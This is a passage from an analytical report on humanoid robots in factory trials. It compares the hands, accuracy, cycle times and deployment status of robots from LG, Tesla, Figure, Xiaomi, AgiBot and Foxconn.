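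LG soon decided to use CLOiD in factories before homes. In June, ETNews reported that LG was considering using it in a Korean plant as early as the end of the year, probably to carry materials and not for complicated processes. It said that home robots need to be more finished and face more regulation. Jeon Hye-jeong, a researcher at LG, gave a similar reason in September, saying that children and pets may suddenly run in front of a household robot.

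In *LG전자 "로봇, 다음 먹거리로 고민"…'원 LG'로 클로이드 키운다*, 권 (2026) also reports Jeon's plan for LG to test robots in its own factories first and then take them to other companies' plants, followed by warehouses, shops and finally homes. Samsung similarly plans to start with factories and move to homes later. LG is also working on a hand similar to Samsung's. Jeon said it would have five fingers and a sense of touch, and that LG was developing it with its sister company LG Innotek, which makes cameras and sensors.

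### Washer tops and drain pumps

The first factory tests took place in the United States. In August, 박 (2026) reported in *LG·엔비디아 휴머노이드 내년 1분기 출격…美공장에 투입* that the wheeled CLOiD would go to LG's Tennessee washing machine plant within the year. Nam (2026) writes in *LG to unveil bipedal humanoid robot at CES 2027* that testing has been under way there since August.

LG's Tennessee plant already has about 300 industrial robots, and roughly 70% of its processes are automated, according to 황 (2026), in *LG전자 美 테네시 공장, 누적 생산 1000만대 돌파*. CLOiD's tasks are carrying washing machine top panels and aligning and loading drain pumps. Drain pumps are smaller than the panels, which two hands can hold by the edges, and have to face the right way. Handling them is therefore closer to the precise manipulation Samsung wants, though LG hasn't said how accurately the robot must place them.

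LG has not published CLOiD's speed either, but the plant's output gives an idea of how fast it would need to work. The plant can make 1.55 million washing machines a year, or one about every 12 seconds if it runs 20 hours a day for 250 days. If four lines share the work equally, each needs a top panel about every 46 seconds. A robot that travels a total of ten metres per panel at half a metre per second spends 20 of those seconds driving. At a success rate of 99%, about 62 panel deliveries would fail each day, and a dropped panel may be too scratched to use.

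These are tests, and LG has not announced a date for regular use. Nam (2026) reports in *LG Electronics' Tennessee plant tops 10 mil. units in cumulative production* that LG plans to train robots with data from the tests, and 황 adds that a "data factory" in Seoul will process the data. LG Electronics (2026) announced in August that it was using Nvidia's robotics technology at the Seoul site. Operators also control robots there to record manufacturing and sorting tasks. Jeon complained that this is slow and expensive, because ten hours of work produce at most ten hours of data, and 20 hours may produce only ten if many attempts go wrong.

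LG is also preparing for safety questions about robots working near people. In November it agreed to help Korea's robot industry institute develop a way to assess humanoids, and it plans to seek a pilot safety certificate for CLOiD, according to 황. A certificate would cover the risk of collisions and malfunctions, but not whether the robot loads pumps correctly.

The table lists what the two companies have disclosed about the factory work. "No figure" means neither the company nor the press has published one.

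| | Atlas | CLOiD |
|---|---|---|
| Factory task | Putting car parts in order for the line | Carrying washer tops, aligning and loading drain pumps |
| Part weight | No figure for the task, but the robot can handle 30 kg in sustained work | No figure |
| Tolerance | No figure | No figure |
| Hand | Touch sensors in fingers and palm, number of fingers undisclosed | Five independently driven fingers, with a touch-sensing hand in development |
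| Success rate | No figure | No figure |
| Cycle time | No figure | No figure |
| Date | Sequencing from 2028, assembly by 2030 | Tests since August 2026, no date for regular use |

Samsung's workplace trials in 2027 would start after LG's but before Hyundai's first planned deployment, although Atlas has been practising factory work since at least 2025.

### LG's other factory robots

LG's production technology institute develops industrial robots by combining whatever functions a job requires, without assuming that the robots should look like people. Jeong Dae-hwa, who heads the institute, described this approach in a talk on 25 November, as 권 (2026) reported in *LG전자, 세탁기 공정에 피지컬 AI 적용…"종착점은 자율공장*. One of the institute's machines, a wheeled base with an arm and sensors, finds and collects bags of factory waste.

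Another robot has learned to hang washer tops on the moving hooks of a paint line. People showed it the movement repeatedly by teleoperation. Hanging the tops is harder than carrying a panel because the hooks keep moving. 권 doesn't identify the robot as CLOiD and reports that LG is still preparing to test CLOiD on picking up things like bags in a factory, so the paint-line result shouldn't count as evidence for the humanoid.

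Jeong said that automating combined jobs, such as feeding in parts and dealing with the empty boxes, used to cost several hundred million won and now costs 60 to 70 million, or very roughly $45,000. He also wants to have a robot doing a new job within a week, whereas automation projects used to take months. If LG can do this with simple machines, the argument that humanoids save money on retooling weakens, including for Samsung. But these are LG's own figures for handling parts and boxes, and they may not apply to threading a flexible cable into a phone.

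LG will nevertheless present a two-legged version of CLOiD at its CES event on 5 January 2027, and the invitation shows it walking into a living space. Nam's sources say LG is developing three versions in different sizes and their hands should be more dexterous. LG told analysts early demand for humanoids could come from manufacturing and research, but so far it has tested only the wheeled version on a production line.

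## Tesla's Optimus and Figure's robots

Like Samsung, and unlike Hyundai and LG, Tesla treats the hand as the hardest part of the robot, but it has shown little factory work by its humanoid, Optimus, so far. By contrast, robots from the American start-up Figure worked at a BMW plant for much of 2025, on a job that required little finger dexterity, and Figure published some of the numbers from that work.

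### Which Optimus is current

The current version is Optimus 3, or Gen 3. Tesla has started building it but had not formally unveiled it as of early December 2026. Its predecessor, version 2.5, performed kung fu at a film premiere in October 2025. Tesla then planned to unveil version 3 in February or March 2026, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025). The Miami Herald noted that the first quarter passed without the unveiling, and Electrek's *Tesla pushes Optimus V3 reveal later this year* (2026) reported another postponement in April. 中财网's *马斯克承认Optimus V3延期8个月 明年Q4才能规模化量产* (2026) puts the delay at eight months and reports that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, gave no new date at the shareholders' meeting on 3 December.

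Ubergizmo's *Leaked Tesla Optimus Humanoid Robot Gen 3 Cleaner Look* (2026) describes gold-and-black images that surfaced in September, ahead of the robot's official announcement. Jin (2026), in *Tesla случайно показала робота Optimus Gen 3 до официального анонса*, traces them to Tesla's Android app.

On 5 December Tesla's British branch posted a film of an Optimus hand to advertise an exhibition in London. iNews24's *테슬라 로봇 손, 시계 조립하고 산딸기도 살며시* (박, 2026) presumes that it is a concept film, and it is unclear whether a real hand performed any of the tasks shown or what controlled it. In the film, the hand fits a part into a watch, lays the last card on a house of cards, picks up a raspberry without crushing it and passes a coin between its fingers. The coin trick is in-hand manipulation, the skill that press reports emphasize in Samsung's hand.

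Musk himself gave a reason to be cautious about robot demonstrations when he told investors in July that the impressive ones on the internet were pre-programmed or remote-controlled, according to the transcript on AllMind (2026). In October he promised that within a month or two there would be a film of Optimus doing tasks that nobody had programmed in advance.

### What Tesla has said about the hand

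In 2024 Tesla showed a hand with 22 degrees of freedom, twice the 11 of its previous hand. Press reports give a similar figure for Samsung's HR, which they say has 20 motors per hand. According to iNews24, Tesla puts the motors in the forearm and moves the fingers with a mechanism modelled on human tendons.

Less is known about touch. Tesla advertised touch sensing on all the fingers when it showed version 2 in December 2023, but for version 3 it hasn't published the number of sensors, the smallest force they can detect, the fingertip force or the weight of the hand. It also hasn't confirmed that version 3 keeps all 22 degrees of freedom. Musk said in July that the hand would match human dexterity and later exceed it.

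### Motors in the forearm

Human hands work in much the same way. Most of the muscles that bend the fingers are in the forearm, and tendons run from them through the wrist.

The main benefit is space. A forearm 25 cm long and 8 cm thick has a volume of about 1,260 cubic centimetres, more than five times the 230 cubic centimetres of the palm described earlier. Larger motors fit there, and they can produce the same force with less gearing.

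Moving the motors from the palm to the forearm also makes the arm easier to move. The wrist no longer has to carry them, and the elbow needs less torque to hold them up. If the motors weigh 1 kg in total, the elbow needs about 3.4 newton-metres to hold them up in the palm, 35 cm away, and about 1.2 in the forearm, 12 cm away. The difference is larger when the arm swings, because resistance to acceleration grows with the square of the distance. Motors in the palm are therefore more than eight times as hard to get moving.

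The drawback is that every cable has to cross the wrist. If a cable passes 10 mm from the wrist's axis, bending the wrist by 30 degrees lengthens or shortens its path by about 5.2 mm. With a pulley of 8 mm radius at the knuckle, that would turn the finger by

30° × 10 / 8 = 37.5°

even though the finger's motor hasn't moved. The controller therefore has to drive the finger motors whenever the wrist bends, just to keep the fingers still. If its correction is 2% off, the knuckle is wrong by 0.75 degrees and the tip of an 80 mm finger by about 1 mm, ten times the error allowed for the steel pin.

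Engineers can reduce the effect by routing cables close to the wrist's axis, but there isn't room for all of them. A hand with 22 independent movements needs 44 cables if each movement has one cable to bend the joint and another to straighten it. Springs can replace half of these. Cables inside sheaths keep the same length when the wrist bends, but they create more friction.

Friction also changes with the wrist's position. With a friction coefficient of 0.1, bending a cable by a further 60 degrees at the wrist reduces its pull by another 10%, so the hand presses less hard for the same motor command than it would with a straight wrist. Under the same load, a 30 cm cable from the forearm also stretches three times as much as a 10 cm cable from the palm. Touch sensors in the fingertips can correct much of the error in force, and cameras can correct some of the error in position, but a hand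 without either has to rely on a model of its cables.

Putting the motors in the forearm also makes repairs harder. A hand with its motors in the palm can come off at the wrist, but forearm motors are connected to the hand by cables, so a technician may have to replace the whole forearm or thread and tighten new cables.

In Samsung's patent application, the actuators are in the palm, so the cables would not cross the wrist. If the prototype follows that design, Samsung has avoided Tesla's most awkward control problem but has to fit its motors into a much smaller space.

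### The hand as a cause of delay

In October 2025, Musk told investors that the hand and forearm were harder to engineer than the rest of the robot combined. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*, reports that when an analyst asked on Tesla's October 2026 call where the design was still changing, an Optimus engineer named the hand as one of the hardest areas, along with custom gears whose reliability was still in doubt. Musk agreed that the hand was the main issue. The fingers have to be soft enough for delicate objects but, because they can't heal, also durable enough to survive constant wear.

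Human skin replaces its outer layer roughly once a month, but a robot's fingertip only gets thinner, and its touch sensors are usually just beneath the surface.

Musk also said Tesla had to make sure the robot doesn't wear out after a month of use, though he didn't say that current hands fail that soon. A hand that performs one operation every ten seconds around the clock completes about 259,000 operations in 30 days, more than half of the 450,000 cycles in Honda's test.

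Whether the robot saves money also depends on how long its hands last. The research firm TrendForce expects hands to make up 20–30% of a humanoid's hardware cost in the long run, according to iNews24. 凤凰网科技's *一文看懂2026特斯拉股东大会* (2026) reports that the cost of making an Optimus is approaching the expected cost of the Cybercab, Tesla's driverless car, which is priced at $29,990. If a robot's hardware cost $24,000 and its hands made up a quarter of that, a pair would cost $6,000, and replacing it every month would cost $72,000 a year. The robot in the earlier example saved between $20,000 and $125,000 a year, depending on local wages, so monthly replacement would cost more than half of the larger saving and several times the smaller one.

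The hand's share of the delay is harder to establish. The most direct claim comes from the broker Longport, which relays second-hand reports that Musk gave up a target of 5,000 robots for 2025 mainly because of the hand's design. On the record, Musk has always listed other causes too, including AI that still needs work. In April he said nobody could predict the year's output because the robot had 10,000 unique parts and an entirely new production line.

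Gears are one example of the supply problem. A million robots would need 14 million *harmonic reducers* (compact gears with almost no backlash), about six times the world's current output, according to 量子位's *特斯拉机器人明年交付，目标年产百万台！* (2026). Each robot would have 14 of them, but two hands with 22 degrees of freedom each have 44 in total, so most of the finger joints must use another kind of gear or none.

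### What Optimus does at Tesla

Very little factory work by Optimus is on record. In January 2026, an investor asked how many robots were doing production tasks in Tesla's plants. Musk answered that Optimus had done "some basic tasks" but was still in research and development, according to the transcript in MarketBeat's *Tesla Q4 2025 Earnings Report* (2026). He said Tesla wasn't using it "in a material way" and that the work was mainly for the robot to learn. He didn't say how many robots were involved or what the tasks were. Musk has also described robots that walk around Tesla's Palo Alto offices day and night and lead visitors to meeting rooms, which tests their legs and batteries but barely tests their hands.

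Tesla ended production of its Model S and Model X cars partly to make room for Optimus at its plant in Fremont, California, according to Axios' *Tesla's earnings rise, but AI expenses are adding up* (2026). By October it had started early production there and installed most of a line designed to make a million robots a year, but Musk expected to need at least another year to reach that rate. He aims to deliver robots to other companies around the end of 2027, first for industrial jobs that are dangerous, repetitive or run around the clock. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026) sensibly describes nearly everything from the December meeting as a target.

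Tesla plans to have 10,000 to 20,000 of its first Optimus robots practise in an "Optimus Academy". Lambert explains that Tesla needs the academy because it has no fleet of working robots to collect data as its cars do. Ten thousand robots practising for 20 hours a day would produce 200,000 hours of data daily, whereas T-Rex's general training on a robot used only 100 hours. The academy is still a plan, but Samsung has announced nothing on that scale.

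Tesla also wants Optimus to learn by watching its factory workers. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software, said in July that a robot with human proportions and dexterity could learn directly from people, with a few high-quality demonstrations added later. This is another reason to put the motors in the forearm, which makes human-sized fingers easier to build. Brooks's objection that video leaves out force still applies, but the robots could learn about force by practicing in the academy if their touch sensors are good and their fingers last long enough.

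Samsung stands to gain from Optimus as a chip supplier, even if the robot competes with its own. On the July call, Musk thanked Samsung and the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC for building plants to make the AI chips for Tesla's robots and driverless taxis.

### Figure's 11 months at BMW

Figure has reported much more, though it leaves out the most important results. BMW first tried Figure's second robot, Figure 02, for several weeks in 2024 at its plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, according to BMW Group. In November 2025, Figure described a later, longer trial in *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*.

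The robot loaded sheet metal for welding. It took three parts from racks or bins and placed them on a *fixture*, a frame that holds them in position. Ordinary industrial robots then welded them. Each part had to be within 5 mm of its proper place, which is 50 times the error allowed for the steel pin, and the robot had about two seconds to put it there. The parts also keep their shape, and the robot doesn't need to turn them within its grasp. Figure 02's hands have 16 degrees of freedom, more than this job needs. Figure doesn't give the weight of the parts.

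Figure reports that its robots ran for more than 1,250 hours, handled 90,000 parts and contributed to 30,000 cars. The robots worked ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday, so 1,250 hours is about 25 weeks of full shifts, or around half of the 11 months. In April 2025, a BMW spokesman told Fortune (2025) that the robot was still practising outside production hours and would "very soon" load parts for short periods on the live line, which fits this estimate. The spokesman also said that a single robot would do a single task at any one time. Assembly Magazine's *Humanoid Robots Complete Trial Project at BMW Assembly Plant* (2025) reports two robots over the whole trial.

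The company set three goals:

- A complete cycle should take 84 seconds, including 37 seconds for loading.
- The robot should load all three parts correctly in more than 99% of cycles per shift.
- Nobody should have to pause or reset the robot during a shift.

Both Figure and heise online's *Humanoid robot Figure 02 helps build over 30,000 BMW X3s* present these as goals, and Figure doesn't say whether the robot met any of them.

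The published totals imply a rough average of 150 seconds per cycle, since 90,000 parts at three per cycle make 30,000 cycles in 1,250 hours. That is well above the goal of 84 seconds, at which the robots could have loaded about 160,000 parts in the same time. Figure doesn't explain the difference. The hours may include tests and waiting for the rest of the line, so the average doesn't prove that the robots were slow. The totals also work out to 720 parts per shift, fewer than the "up to 1,000 placements per day" that BimmerLife (2024) had relayed from a Figure film a year earlier.

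Accuracy is the more serious omission. To load all three parts correctly in 99% of cycles, the robot has to place each part correctly about 99.67% of the time, and about 300 of the trial's 30,000 cycles would still fail. That number of cycles is also about the minimum for testing Hauser's 99.99% standard. Figure presumably has the data and could have published one of the first serious tests of a humanoid against that standard.

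Figure is more open about hardware failures. The forearm failed most often, although the company doesn't say how often. Three degrees of freedom had to fit into a tight space that got hot. A circuit board there passed messages between the main computer and the wrist motors, with cables that flexed as the wrist moved. In the next robot, Figure 03, the company removed the board and the moving cables and connected each wrist motor's controller directly to the computer.

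These were electrical parts for the wrist, so their failures don't show how long Tesla's finger cables will last, but they do suggest that the forearm is a risky place for components. Tesla has to fit the finger motors there too, and a motor holding a heavy part produces heat even when nothing moves. Doubling the motor's torque roughly quadruples the heat, because heat grows with the square of the current.

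### Figure 03 and the move to sequencing

Figure retired Figure 02 after the trial. In 2026 BMW announced that Figure 03 would start work at Spartanburg on parts sequencing, the job Hyundai plans to give Atlas in 2028. According to Torka's *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production*, the parts arrive unsorted, and a small train or a transport robot takes the filled trolley to the assembly workers. BMW hasn't published the number of robots, their speed or their error rate. It describes the work as a project that is still being developed at the plant and at Figure.

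The table sets out what is on record for the three robots.

| | Optimus 3 | Figure 02 | Figure 03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory task | No specific task published | Loading sheet metal for welding | Putting car parts in order |
| Part weight | No figure | No figure | No figure |
| Tolerance | No figure | 5 mm | No figure |
| Hand | 22 degrees of freedom in the 2024 design, motors in the forearm | 16 degrees of freedom | Touch sensors and a camera in the palm |
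| Success rate | No figure | Goal above 99% per shift, no result | No figure |
| Cycle time | No figure | Goal of 84 seconds, no result (average of 150 from the totals) | No figure |
| Status | Early production, deliveries to other companies planned for late 2027 | Retired after the 2025 trial | Sequencing project at BMW announced in 2026 |

Figure changed the hands on Figure 03 more than the robot's job requires. When it introduced the robot in October 2025, Figure said the fingertip sensors could detect a force of three grams, far less than the 50 grams reported for the Mimic hand. That is sensitive enough to detect a light plug touching the rim of its socket. The palm camera can show a small part that the fingers hide from the head camera, until the part covers the lens.

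If 1,000 of the camera's pixels span a width of 20 cm, each covers 0.2 mm, which is fine enough for finding a bracket in a container but coarse for a phone connector with contacts 0.35 mm apart. BMW's sequencing work will test the hand's endurance and the robot's ability to pick the right part from a jumble, but not insertion, because an assembly worker takes the part from the trolley and fits it to the car.

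## Small-part assembly by robots from Xiaomi, AgiBot and Foxconn

Xiaomi, the Chinese phone maker that started selling electric cars in 2024, has used two humanoids to place nuts in its Beijing car factory. AgiBot's robots load tablets into test machines at Longcheer, a contract manufacturer in Nanchang, China. Foxconn has planned since 2025 to use humanoids to build Nvidia's servers in Houston. These jobs are closer to what Samsung has in mind than lifting wheels or loading sheet metal, although only Xiaomi has published results for a very small part.

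### Xiaomi's nut station

In March 2026 Xiaomi announced that its robots had worked on their own for three hours at a station that fastens nuts to a car's cast floor. The nuts are self-tapping, which means they cut their own thread as they turn. Xiaomi Tech's *How Xiaomi's Tactile-Enabled Robot Graduates from Lab to Automotive Assembly Line*, a condensed copy of the company's own article, describes the steps:

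1. The robot takes a nut from an automatic feeder.
2. It places the nut on a pin in a fixture.
3. A sliding table and the station's own tightening machine do the rest.

The robot therefore never tightens anything. It puts a part with a hole onto a pin, which is the steel pin example in reverse.

The nut has *splines*, or grooves, on the inside that must line up with the pin for the nut to seat properly. According to ChinaEVHome's *Xiaomi Humanoid Robot Hits 90.2% Success Rate in Auto Factory Pilot* (2026), the nut also sits differently in the robot's grip each time, and the magnetic pin pulls on it before it is in place. If a nut had 12 evenly spaced grooves, it would fit every 30 degrees, so the robot would never have to turn it more than 15 degrees. Even for such a small turn, the robot has to work out the direction while its fingers hide the grooves. If it gets this wrong, the nut jams,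 sits loosely or misses the pin.

The robot has cameras on its head and wrists and touch sensors in its fingertips, and it measures the positions of its joints. According to Robotics and Automation News (2026), Xiaomi combines these inputs because cameras become unreliable when the light changes or something blocks the view, while touch alone can be misleading if the robot brushes against nearby equipment.

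Two AI models guide the hands. Xiaomi-Robotics-0 is a *vision-language-action model*, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements, and TacRefineNet uses touch to fine-tune the grasp. Xiaomi first trained the system on stored data, then improved it through reinforcement learning on real robots. In the second stage, one network proposes movements while another estimates how well they will turn out. Data from the cameras, touch sensors and joint positions determine the score for each attempt. Xiaomi says this reduces the need for teleoperated demonstrations.

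Xiaomi also uses simulation, but mainly for balance. Its robot stands at a station and doesn't need to walk. One controller takes less than a millisecond to calculate how to move the whole body. It puts balance first, followed in strict order by safety, the task and everything else, so it moves the hand only in ways that keep the robot upright. Xiaomi trained a second controller in simulation to recover from disturbances.

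The robots installed the nuts on both sides correctly in 90.2% of cycles and kept to 76 seconds per cycle, the fastest pace the line requires. Three hours at that pace is about 142 cycles, so about 14 failed, or one every 13 minutes. If the two sides fail independently, each nut went on correctly about 95% of the time. By Xiaomi's own numbers, the problem was accuracy rather than speed, although its president, Lu Weibing, called keeping up with the line the biggest challenge, according to TechRepublic's *Chinese Robot 'Interns' Hit 90% Success Rate in Factory Floor Test*.

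TechNode's *Xiaomi updates progress on humanoid robots in auto factory* (2026) reports that the success rate had risen to 98% by July. The human workers' rate of 99% is the closest thing to a published accuracy requirement for the station, and the robots fell short of it. They failed twice as often as people, about once an hour instead of once every two hours. This comparison is uncertain. If the July test lasted three hours like the first one, it included only about three failures, so the robots' true failure rate could be anywhere from roughly 0.4% to 6%.

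### An eight-hour shift on a different job

In July Xiaomi also reported 90% success rates on two new tasks, sorting side panels for the centre console and folding empty boxes. The panels are large, irregular and slightly flexible. *小米机器人亮出4个月“实习成绩单”* (辛, 2026) describes how the robot takes a panel from a box and slides it into a slot on a trolley. If the panel catches, the robot detects the resistance, shifts its hand and tries again. It also adjusts the panel within its grasp, and rests its other hand on the edge of the box when it leans over to reach a distant panel.

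*Xiaomi ha convertido su fábrica de coches eléctricos en una escuela* (Parolari, 2026) points out that the 98% figure applies to a single task and that people still have to step in. Xiaomi addressed the need for human intervention in its next announcement. According to Gasgoo's *Xiaomi Discloses Dual-Line Robotics Progress* (2026), the robots completed their first eight-hour shift in November, met the full day's production requirement and corrected their own errors.

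They did this at the panel station, though, and Xiaomi hasn't reported a comparable run with nuts. Maxam (2026), in *Xiaomi's humanoid robots complete a full 8-hour shift at its EV factory*, cites Electrek's point that the company gave neither a parts count nor a success rate for the shift. If the panel station also runs at 76 seconds, eight hours is about 380 cycles. At July's 90% success rate, about 38 of them would fail at first, so how many the robots corrected, and how long that took, matters a great deal.

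According to a Japanese blog post that Maxam also cites, the robots charged twice, after about three and six hours. A humanoid upper body on wheels helped the two-legged robots with materials.

### AgiBot's tablets at Longcheer

Longcheer designs and makes devices for brands including Xiaomi, Lenovo and Samsung, according to Yicai Global's *China's AgiBot Ships 15,000th Humanoid Robot as Factory Livestream Test Concludes*. So one of Samsung's suppliers already uses humanoid-like robots on an electronics line, though nothing suggests that the tablets they handle are Samsung's.

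The G2 robot from AgiBot, a young Shanghai company, picks a finished tablet off a conveyor belt and places it in a fixture, where a machine tests it. The robot then removes the tablet and puts it with the good or the faulty ones. The Shanghai government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026) reports accuracy within 1 mm, ten times the error allowed for the steel pin. It also reports a 100% success rate at telling good tablets from bad, but the test machine presumably makes that judgement.

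This is electronics manufacturing, but not small-part assembly. A tablet is flat, rigid and easy to see, and the robot doesn't need to turn it between its fingers. Humanoid Guide's *AGIBOT scales semi-humanoid robots in electronics lines* classes the G2 as semi-humanoid. The G2 has a wheeled base, according to Particle News' *AGIBOT sets 2026 deployment year one after robots go live* (2026), and two arms with seven joints each. It is unclear whether the Longcheer robots have fingers or grippers, but a two-jaw gripper or suction cup would be enough for the job.

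AgiBot's published figures for its G2 robot are hard to reconcile. In April the company reported that a G2 had completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error, according to CnTechPost's *Agibot G2 achieves zero errors in 8-hour continuous factory operation* (2026). That is 285 an hour, or one every 12.6 seconds. AgiBot itself gives up to 310 tablets an hour and 19–20 seconds per operation. But one operation every 20 seconds is only 180 an hour, so either the robot works on more than one tablet at a time, perhaps with one in each arm, or the higher figure covers more than one robot.

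The reported success rate varies even more, from over 99% on AgiBot's website to over 99.9% in its news-agency release. At about 3,000 tablets per shift, that is the difference between fewer than 30 failures and fewer than three.

The best evidence comes from a public test in late June, when AgiBot livestreamed eight robots doing this work over six days. Yicai Global reports a success rate of 99.99% for more than 17,000 tablets, which implies one or two failures. No other robot described here has come as close to the standard Hauser set for Samsung, but the test would show with 95% confidence only that the true success rate is above about 99.96%.

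It also depends on what AgiBot counts as a failure. *What Agibot G2 actually does on a tablet production line* raises this question, as well as the question of what happens after a failure. If a worker straightens a crooked tablet and the robot carries on, AgiBot could still count the result as a success.

The hours are also uncertain. Yicai Global reports that the robots worked from 8 a.m. to 7 p.m., but the Shanghai government says the test ran around the clock, and Robotics 24/7's *AGIBOT rolls off 15,000th robot from production line* gives a total of about 100 hours. Six 11-hour days come to 66 hours, close to the "more than 64 hours" in a July release from AgiBot (2026). AgiBot had claimed over 140 hours in April, so the July number may cover only the livestream.

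Even at 66 hours, 17,000 tablets is about 260 an hour for the whole line. If eight robots shared the work equally, each handled about 32 an hour, or one every two minutes. They may have spent most of their time waiting for the line, or each tablet may have gone through several test stations. AgiBot has not explained the rate, so outsiders cannot work out how much one robot contributes.

AgiBot also says it integrated the robots into the line within 36 hours and without custom tooling. The 36 hours evidently exclude most of the preparation, which weakens the claim as an argument for flexible robots over fixed machines. Rocking Robots' *Embodied AI deployment in consumer electronics precision manufacturing mass production line* quotes a Longcheer manager who puts the whole project at four months. The robots had also been working on a secondary line since December 2025. I-Connect007's *AgiBot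 Achieves First Real-World Deployment of Reinforcement Learning in Industrial Robotics* reports that Longcheer's pilot line had earlier served as a test site for reinforcement learning on real robots. Xiaomi trained its nut-fitting robots in a similar way, perhaps because contact is hard to simulate.

AgiBot planned to have 100 robots at Longcheer by the third quarter of 2026. Eight were operating there in June, and it is unclear how many AgiBot has added since.

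### Foxconn's plans for Houston

Foxconn is the world's largest electronics manufacturer and builds AI servers for Nvidia. In 2025 the two companies were discussing using humanoid robots at a new Houston plant, where production of Nvidia's GB300 servers was due to start in early 2026. According to TechRadar's *Nvidia could use humanoid robots to build AI servers*, the tasks include inserting cables and assembling parts, and Foxconn chose Houston because the building is spacious and has a new layout.

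Accounts of what the robots could already do differ, though they draw on the same Reuters story. TrendForce reports that Foxconn had shown humanoids that May handling objects, plugging in cables and doing assembly work. Techzine's *Nvidia and Foxconn are testing humanoid robots in an AI server factory* reports only that the robots were being trained for such work. Foxconn had also tried robots from the Chinese company UBTech. According to GuruFocus' *Nvidia & Foxconn to Use Humanoid Bots in Houston*, Foxconn planned to present two prototypes of its own in November, one with legs and one with wheels.

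In October 2025, Foxconn officially announced its plan to deploy humanoid robots on a production line, as Pierce (2025) reported in *Foxconn to Deploy Humanoid Robots on Production Line*. The robots were to use Nvidia's Isaac GR00T N models. Digital Watch's *Humanoid robots set to power Foxconn's new Nvidia server plant in Houston* describes the robots as able to do delicate assembly and change tasks through software updates.

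By March 2026, the plan looked much more modest. Foxconn engineer Wei-Jiun Lee said at Nvidia's GTC conference that the company would install "fewer than 10" humanoids in Houston in mid-April, according to *Foxconn's Humanoid Push Will Start Small in Houston, Engineer Says* (Tuddenham and Sahota, 2026). The robots on show had wheels and fixed grippers, which Foxconn plans to swap for other tools depending on the task. They moved parts, drove screws and handled materials. Tuddenham and Sahota list no tasks that involve plugging in a cable, and Lee told them "We don't have a timeline" when they asked about harder work.

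Even these few robots may not have arrived. Tuddenham and Sahota wrote on 20 April that Foxconn was about to deploy them, and the company declined to say more about the scale. NVIDIA's *Foxconn Develops Physical AI-Enabled Smart Factories With Digital Twins* describes Foxconn as practising cable insertion in simulation and "exploring" humanoids. According to Liao (2026), in *Foxconn charts its own path beyond humanoid robot hype*, robots got less attention at Foxconn's technology day in late 2026 than the year before, and the company looked beyond two-legged machines to industrial and medical ones. Foxconn has demonstrated a wheeled robot that drives screws, but it has only announced humanoids that plug in server cables on a production line.

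### Do these jobs need legs and fingers?

| | Xiaomi | AgiBot | Foxconn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Placing nuts on pins, sorting console panels | Loading finished tablets into test fixtures | Moving parts and driving screws |
| Tolerance | No figure | 1 mm | No figure |
| Hand | Fingers with touch sensors | Unclear | Fixed grippers |
| Base | Two legs, with some help from a wheeled robot | Wheels | Wheels |
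| Success rate | 98% for nuts, 90% for panels (July) | Over 99% to 99.99% | No figure |
| Cycle time | 76 seconds | 19–20 seconds per operation | No figure |
| Robots at work | Two in the nut trial | Eight in June 2026 | Fewer than ten planned, arrival unconfirmed |

The evidence against legs is fairly strong. AgiBot and Foxconn both chose wheels for electronics plants, and Xiaomi's two-legged robots stood in place at the nut station. At the panel station, the robot has to lean over a box and brace itself, but a wheeled robot with a torso that bends at the waist could do the same. Steps and narrow aisles would favour legs, but Foxconn avoided them by choosing a roomy new building.

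The need for fingers is harder to judge. AgiBot's 99.99% success rate is far better than Xiaomi's 98%, but a tablet is much easier to place than a splined nut, so the difference is little evidence about hands. Companies also choose jobs that suit their robots. If they give simple grippers only simple work, high success rates don't show that grippers could do the rest of electronics assembly.

Xiaomi's nut trial shows that a robot hand can place a small part at production-line speed, but not that the job requires a hand. A feeder that delivered every nut in the same orientation and a gripper shaped to hold it would remove much of the difficulty with the splines. Xiaomi Tech lists the dexterous hand's efficiency among the problems to solve before wider use, along with speed, pass rate and whole-body coordination. However, 辛 reports that the company is working on a better hand, with more degrees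 of freedom.

Simple grippers also have an advantage in training. Xiaomi's newer model, Xiaomi-Robotics-1, learned from more than 100,000 hours of real-world manipulation, about 1,000 times the teleoperated data in T-Rex's general training. People collected this data with hand-held devices, which are typically two-jaw grippers with a camera, although Maxam calls it robot data. A robot with a similar gripper can copy the recorded movements almost directly. For a five-fingered hand, the recordings show where to move but not what each finger should do.

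Swapping tools, as Foxconn intends, makes a gripper more versatile but takes time. If each change takes ten seconds and a station needs three tools per cycle, the robot loses 30 seconds per product. That may be acceptable for a server that spends ten minutes at the station, but it would take up the entire cycle on a phone line with 30-second cycles. A hand that can hold a part, move a cable aside and pick up a screwdriver would therefore be more useful to Samsung than to Foxconn, unless Samsung divides the work among several simpler robots.

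Simple machines fall short most obviously when handling cables. A robot with fixed grippers needs its second arm to guide the loose cable, and it can't straighten a tilted plug in its grip. Sanctuary AI's 99.5% result in plugging in wires suggests that robots can do some of this work without a humanoid body, at least at a well-defined station.

IT之家's *小米机器人首次完成汽车工厂8小时产线级作业验证* (2026) names cockpit assembly and the fitting of wiring harnesses, the bundles of cable that run through a car, as two jobs that humanoids are unlikely to master soon. Five-fingered hands have their clearest potential advantage in harness work, but none of Xiaomi, AgiBot and Foxconn has published a success rate for plugging in a cable on a production line.
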